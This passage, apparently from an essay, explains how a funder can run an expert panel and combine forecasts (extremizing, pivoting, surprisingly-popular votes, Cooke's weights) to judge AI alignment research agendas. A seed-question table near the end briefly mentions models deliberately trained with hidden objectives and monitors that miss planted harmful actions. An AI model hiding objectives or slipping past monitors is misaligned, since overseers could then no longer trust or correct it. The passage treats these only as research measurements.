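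The funder should list several qualified people for each pair of seats without asking their views, and draw names at random. No two panel members should come from the same research group. The funder should also record who declines, in case most of them are known to doubt the agenda.

The process could take seven weeks and about seven hours of each expert's time. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* covers the preparation of each step in more detail.

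| When | What happens | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2 | The funder fills the seats and asks each person about employers, funders and main influences | Too many people from one camp |
| Week 3 | Two outsiders restate the questions, and the organisers fix any that they read differently | False agreement and disagreement |
| Week 4 | Experts privately give probabilities for the statement and its parts, with reasons, and answer 20 seed questions about experiments due within a year | Copying and deference |
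| Week 5 | The facilitator sends everyone all twelve answers without names or an average, and a list of the evidence with each item appearing once | Counting shared evidence twice |
| Week 6 | The panel holds a two-hour call, starting with the evidence that the fewest people had seen | Time spent only on what everyone already knows |
| Week 6, within two days of the call | Experts answer privately again and name the item on the list that changed their mind, if any | Conformity |
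| Week 7 | The organisers take the median within each camp and then across camps, and publish both rounds | Domination by one camp, and lost dissent |
| A year later | The organisers score the seed questions | Guesswork about the error correlation |

Experts should submit their first answers before they discuss the questions with each other or put them to a language model. The facilitator should have no stake in debate or in capability evaluation.

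The funder can decide which round to trust from the reasons members give for changing their answers in week 6. Suppose the median probability that the statement is true rises from 30% to 45%, and the range of answers narrows from 5–70% to 35–50%. If most of those who moved up name an experiment that only two members had known about, 45% is the better estimate. If they name nothing on the list, or say they were out of line with the group, the funder should stay with 30% and the wider range.

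## Correcting for shared information after the answers are in

Once the panel has answered, the funder has to combine the answers into one number. Most people use an average or a median, but both give too little weight to evidence that only one expert has.

Suppose ten experts each estimate how often human judges accept a false claim in a debate between AI systems. All ten have read a published experiment in which judges accepted 30% of 100 false claims. Each expert has also run a private experiment of the same size, and the private results average 20%. Each expert gives equal weight to the two experiments they know about, since both are the same size, so the ten estimates average 25%.

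Someone who could see all eleven experiments would weight those equally instead:

(30 + 10 × 20) / 11 ≈ 20.9%

The average gives the published experiment half the weight when it should get only an eleventh, even though every expert reasoned correctly. Palley and Soll give the general rule in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*. If the shared evidence contains *m* observations and each of *n* experts has *l* private ones, the shared evidence should get a weight of *m*/(*m* + *nl*). In the average it gets *m*/(*m* + *l*) however many experts there are, so a thousand experts in the same position would still average 25%.

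Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, instead describes the fault as too little use of private evidence. In an earlier example, ten experts each reported a likelihood ratio of 2, made up of a shared demonstration worth 1.6 and a private experiment worth 1.25. Averaging the reports on a logarithmic scale leaves the ratio at 2, which correctly counts the demonstration once but gives each private experiment only a tenth of its full weight. The correct ratio was 14.9, or about 2^3.9. A funder who reaches it by raising 2 to a power has counted the demonstration 3.9 times and each private experiment 0.39 times, so overcounting the demonstration offsets undercounting the experiments.

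Medians and trimmed averages have the same limitation. In Satopää's example, one doctor reads a patient's scan, another reads the blood test, and each says the patient is 90% likely to be healthy. Someone who had seen both results would be more confident, but every kind of average gives 90%.

### Extremizing

The simplest correction is to push the average probability away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. A common method is to convert the average to odds and raise the odds to a power *a* greater than 1. For example, an average of 70% is odds of 2.33, and with *a* = 2 the odds become 5.44, or 84%.

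*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron and colleagues, 2014) explains why moving a combined forecast away from 50% can help. The first reason is that probabilities stop at 0% and 100%. An expert who should say 95% can err upwards by only 5 points but downwards by much more, so random errors pull the average towards 50%, though not the median. The second reason, which applies to the median too, is that each expert is cautious because they have seen only some of the evidence. If the others have seen different evidence, the group as a whole has less reason for caution.

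Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, show that the right combined forecast depends on whether the forecasters saw different evidence. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one, and two forecasters each see a flip that lands heads, so each gives a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. If they saw separate flips, the combined forecast should be 4/5, which extremizing with *a* = 2 gives. If they saw the same flip, it should stay at 2/3. The individual forecasts are identical in both cases, so a formula that uses only the forecasts cannot give the right answer in both.

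Extremizing when both experts saw the same flip adds (4/5 − 2/3)², or about 0.018, to the expected Brier score, and so does failing to extremize when they saw separate flips.

Shared evidence can even make the average too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which two experts predict whether a borrower will default. Each has seen the records of two earlier loans, and everyone estimates the risk as (defaults + 1)/(loans + 2).

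| Experts' forecasts | Average | Correct answer if they saw four different loans | Correct answer if one loan was the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 75% | 75% | 83% | 80% |
| 75% and 50% | 62.5% | 67% | 60% |

In the bottom row, the first expert saw two defaults and the second saw one. If they had one loan in common, it must have been a default. The average counts that default twice, so the correct answer is closer to 50% than the average is.

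Lichtendahl and colleagues also argue that a forecast should move away from the starting probability, which is often not 50%. Suppose a funder gives an agenda a 20% chance of working, and a panel's average is 35%. Extremizing away from 50% with *a* = 2 would lower the panel's figure to 22%, even though the experts' evidence was favourable. The funder should instead apply the power to the change in the odds. The panel raised the odds from 0.25 to 0.54, a factor of 2.15. Squaring that factor and multiplying by the starting odds gives odds of 1.16, or 54%.

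Squaring is right only if the panel provides as much information as two independent opinions. Under the normal model used earlier, the correct exponent is the effective number of opinions, which a funder can't calculate without knowing the error correlation.

Forecasters estimate the power from questions whose answers are already known. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their method on more than a million home loans. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people to forecast world events, found that extremizing generally made its average forecasts more accurate. But Satopää and colleagues report that teams of superforecasters often needed little or no extremizing, because they were well informed and worked together. A group of alignment researchers who read the same forums may be more like one of these teams than a crowd of strangers.

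### Pivoting

In Palley and Soll's method, published in 2019, each expert gives an estimate and also predicts the average of everyone else's estimates. The difference between the two numbers helps separate shared evidence from private evidence.

Take an expert in the debate example whose private experiment found 20%. Her own estimate is 25%. She knows that the others have read the published experiment, which found 30%, and her best guess for their private results is her own estimate of 25%. She therefore predicts that they will average (30 + 25)/2 = 27.5%. Across the panel, the estimates average 25% and the predictions average 27.5%. The predictions are closer to the published result, so the funder should move the estimate the other way:

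pivoted estimate = average estimate + *k* × (average estimate − average prediction)

Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" uses *k* = 1, which gives 22.5%. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, recommends *k* = 2, which gives 20%. Both are closer than the plain average to 20.9%, the answer from all eleven experiments, and the larger correction is the closer of the two.

The ideal *k* depends on how many experts have private evidence and how good it is, which the funder doesn't know. Rilling proves that in a large crowd, 2 is the largest *k* that is never expected to do worse than the average, whatever those two unknowns are. The proof assumes that everyone has the same shared evidence, that some people also have private evidence of equal quality, and that no two people's private evidence overlaps.

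Rilling tested the method on data from twelve earlier experiments. In three of them, people saw some flips of a biased coin and then estimated how often it would land heads. The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) in percentage points.

| What people saw besides the shared flips | Average | Pivot with *k* = 1 | Pivot with *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone saw private flips | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
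| Some people saw private flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Some people saw extra flips, the same ones for all of them | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The other experiments covered calories, grocery prices, basketball and general knowledge. Pivoting with *k* = 2 beat the average in all twelve experiments, and the improvement was statistically significant in ten. One of the two exceptions was the experiment in the bottom row, where the better-informed people had all seen the same extra flips. Pivoting moves the estimate towards those flips even if they are misleading. Alignment panels could easily have this problem, for example if the only members with unpublished evidence all work at one company and know of the same result.

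The coin experiments had another weakness. Palley and Soll found that people's estimates and their predictions of others' estimates both leaned towards 50%, perhaps because people expect coins to be fair. Pivoting helped less when the coin was heavily biased, which is when this expectation was most wrong.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Votes can be corrected in a similar way. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people to answer a question and to predict how others will answer it. The researchers then choose the answer that gets more votes than predicted, even if it loses the vote.

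Suppose 70% of researchers say that a method will work, but on average they predicted that 80% would say so. "No" then got 30% of the answers instead of the predicted 20%, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

Suppose 90% of researchers would see encouraging evidence if a method will work, and 70% would if it will not. They all know these rates and start from even odds. If 70% then say the method will work, it makes sense to side with the 30% who disagree, because about 90% would have said so if the method worked.

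1. A researcher with encouraging evidence thinks the method is 56% likely to work, votes yes, and predicts that 81% will do the same.
2. A researcher with discouraging evidence thinks it is 25% likely to work, votes no, and predicts that 75% will vote yes.
3. If the method will not work, 70% vote yes and the average prediction is 79%.
4. If it will work, 90% vote yes and the average prediction is 81%.

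A majority votes yes in both cases, so an outsider has to compare the vote with the prediction to tell them apart. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, point out that an answer should count for less if most people would give it whatever the truth is. They also developed a version of the method that gives a probability for each answer instead of picking one.

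Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on questions about US state capitals, with 48% fewer errors. Most people wrongly say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect others to agree, while those who know it is Harrisburg expect to be in the minority. The rule made only 14% fewer errors on general knowledge questions. People usually expected others to be fairly evenly split on these, so the rule could seldom overturn the majority.

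Their test with art professionals is more like judging research. The professionals judged whether modern artworks were worth more than $30,000, and they all knew that most are not. A typical professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional had sensibly allowed for the rarity of expensive art, so the vote counted that shared knowledge once per person. Experts who all know that most research agendas fail could reject a good one in the same way. The surprisingly popular rule lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

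The rule needs a large group. With twelve independent voters, the standard error of a 70% vote share is 13 points, more than the 10-point gap in the example. People can also manipulate the result by predicting a low vote for the answer they favour. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding people for accurate predictions and for answers that prove surprisingly popular, so that they earn the most by being honest.

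### Cooke's weights

In a common version of Cooke's method, also called the classical model, experts answer each seed question with three values: a low one with a 5% chance that the truth is below it, a middle one, and a high one with a 5% chance that the truth is above it. An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration × information

and is zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Calibration is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were exactly right would do at least this badly by chance. Information is higher when the expert gives narrower ranges.

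Here is an example with 20 seed questions. The information scores are invented, and each expert's misses fall equally above and below the range.

| Expert | True values outside the 90% range | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 44% |
| B | 4 | 0.62 | 2 | 55% |
| C | 8 | 0.006 | 3 | 1% |

Expert A is perfectly calibrated, but B gets more weight because B's ranges are narrower and B's extra misses could easily be bad luck. Expert C is badly overconfident and gets almost no weight.

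These weights increase with an expert's accuracy but don't correct for dependence between experts. If the funder adds a colleague of B's who gives identical answers, the two together get 71% of the weight, even though the colleague's answers provide no new information.

Researchers also dispute whether the weights are worth the trouble. Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies conducted between 2006 and 2015. But these comparisons used the same seed questions to set and test the weights, which favours the weights because they partly reflect each expert's luck on those questions. A fair test needs new questions, but Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers can rarely test the weights on the quantities a study is about. Researchers therefore usually set the weights on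 some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

One such study was about whether invasive carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* reports that the study's weighted answers got somewhat worse on questions held back for testing but still beat equally weighted ones. The wider evidence is mixed. Williams and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis by Clemen, which found that Cooke's weights gave more informative but less well-calibrated answers than equal weights, and a 2009 study by Lin and Cheng, which found the two about equally good.

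Part of the dispute is over how many seed questions the method needs. Clemen suggested that it probably needs more than ten. Bolger and Rowe argued in 2015 that ten are too few to show whether an expert is well calibrated. By their estimate, detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments, which is more than any alignment researcher will make.

The case for testing experts is stronger than the case for fine-tuning their weights. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. Twenty questions are enough to identify someone like Expert C, even if they are too few to rank A above B reliably.

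### What is guaranteed when the dependence is unknown

A cautious funder might want a rule for combining experts' answers that works reasonably well however their evidence overlaps. Economists and computer scientists call the search for such a rule robust aggregation. They measure a rule by its regret, the amount by which its expected squared error exceeds that of someone who sees all the evidence and knows how the pieces are related.

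*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) proves that if the experts' evidence can be related in any way, no rule for combining their forecasts can guarantee a regret below 1/4. Ignoring the experts and always saying 50% already guarantees 1/4. The experts' forecasts may be no help even when their combined evidence settles the question. Suppose an event happens exactly when two hidden coins match, and each of two experts sees one coin. Both experts will always say 50%, although someone who saw both coins would know the outcome.

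Stronger assumptions allow better guarantees, though not perfect ones. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) studies how to combine forecasts without knowing the possible states of the world in advance. No rule for that problem can guarantee a regret below about 0.023, even if two experts' evidence is independent given the truth.

de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, assume that a decision maker knows how accurate each source is but not how the sources are correlated. If there are two possible states and two possible actions, the strategy with the best guaranteed result is to follow the single best source and ignore the others.

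Their example is a treatment that gains 30 points for a patient with Covid and loses 20 for one with flu, where the two illnesses are equally likely. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases. Treating everyone who coughs gains an average of ½ × (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 points per patient. A fever occurs in 50% of Covid cases and 90% of flu cases, so the best rule based on fever is to treat people without one, which gains 6.5. If we don't know how often the two symptoms occur together, no rule that uses both can guarantee more than 8.5.

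By this standard, a funder choosing whether to support an agenda can't guarantee a better result with ten equally accurate experts than with one. The standard is very pessimistic because it allows for every possible correlation, including implausible ones. It also requires knowing how accurate each expert is.

De Oliveira and colleagues' result for larger decisions is more useful. When they add a second treatment, for flu, the best guarantee comes from using cough to decide on the first treatment and fever to decide on the second. A funder can likewise split a decision into separate grants and rely on a different expert for each. For example, an experimentalist could decide whether to fund a larger trial of debate, and a theorist whether to fund work on a proof.

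### Which corrections suit alignment agendas

Extremizing is the riskiest choice for a panel drawn from one camp, because the panelists share much of their evidence and there is no track record from which to learn how strongly to extremize. It makes more sense to extremize across camps, after the funder has taken the median within each, but the adjustment should still be modest.

Pivoting and the surprisingly popular rule are better suited to questions that may never be settled, since neither requires knowing how past questions turned out. Both add one question, which asks each member to predict the other members' average answer. But they change nothing when people predict each other correctly, as AE Studio's respondents did when asked about their colleagues' favourite agendas. The experiments that support pivoting used groups of 46 to 165 people.

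A panel of twelve can still use the extra question. Suppose the members put the probability that debate deserves the next $10 million at 30% on average, but predicted that the average would be 40%. Pivoting would lower the estimate to 20% or 10%, depending on *k*, and the funder shouldn't trust either figure from so few people. But the gap suggests that some members have discouraging evidence they think others lack. The facilitator should ask for that evidence before the call.

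Seed questions can check whether any of these corrections would have improved the panel's answers. Williams and colleagues pass on advice that predictions make better seed questions than facts about the past, and that questions from the experts' own field are better than questions from a neighbouring one. For alignment researchers, questions like these could have answers within a year:

| Seed question | What it tests |
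|---|---|
| If another team repeats a named debate experiment, what percentage of the original improvement in judges' accuracy will it find? | Whether experts trust published results too much |
| On how many of 50 new datasets will a sparse autoencoder classify text better than a linear probe? | Whether they overrate a popular tool |
| How many of six teams will discover the hidden objective in a model that someone has deliberately trained to have one? | Whether they can judge a method's practical use |
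| What percentage of planted harmful actions will a named monitoring system miss when tested on the next major model? | Whether they expect methods to survive a change of model |

Each question needs a fixed deadline, a precise rule for deciding the answer, and someone outside the panel to apply it. No panel member should run the experiment. The funder may have to pay for some of the replications, but they would be useful evidence about the agendas anyway.

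The questions should also depend on different facts, so that one mistake about the pace of progress can't make an expert wrong on all of them.

### Errors that everyone shares

None of these corrections can remove an error that affects all of the evidence. Suppose that every debate experiment, published or private, used simpler arguments than future AI systems will produce, and that judges will actually accept 35% of false claims. The panel's average of 25% was then 10 points too low, and pivoting moves it further from the truth, to 22.5% or 20%. Pivoting correctly gives the published experiment less weight, but that experiment's high result had happened to offset part of the shared error.

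Pivoting can't detect a mistake that all the experts share. If the mistake adds *b* to everyone's estimate, it also adds *b* to everyone's prediction of the others' estimates. The gap between the two averages stays the same, so the pivoted estimate is wrong by the full *b*.

Extremizing makes a shared mistake worse by adding confidence to it. The surprisingly popular rule can also select the wrong answer. In the earlier example, suppose the method will not work, but a flaw in the standard experiment gives 90% of researchers encouraging results instead of the expected 70%. They still predict a yes vote of about 81%, so yes is more popular than predicted and the rule selects it. Cooke's weights catch a mistake only if it also affects answers to the seed questions, and a mistaken belief about much more capable systems may not affect answers about experiments with present ones. Following the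 single best expert doesn't help if that expert shares the mistake.

Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can fail when the evidence is misleading, and suggest asking what is more likely "given current evidence". A funder who words the question this way can then allow separately for the chance that the evidence is misleading. Suppose a corrected panel gives an agenda a 90% chance of working, but the funder thinks there is a 25% chance that today's experiments have no bearing on future systems. If they have none, the agenda's probability returns to its starting value of 20%, so the funder's estimate should be 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 20% = 72.5%.
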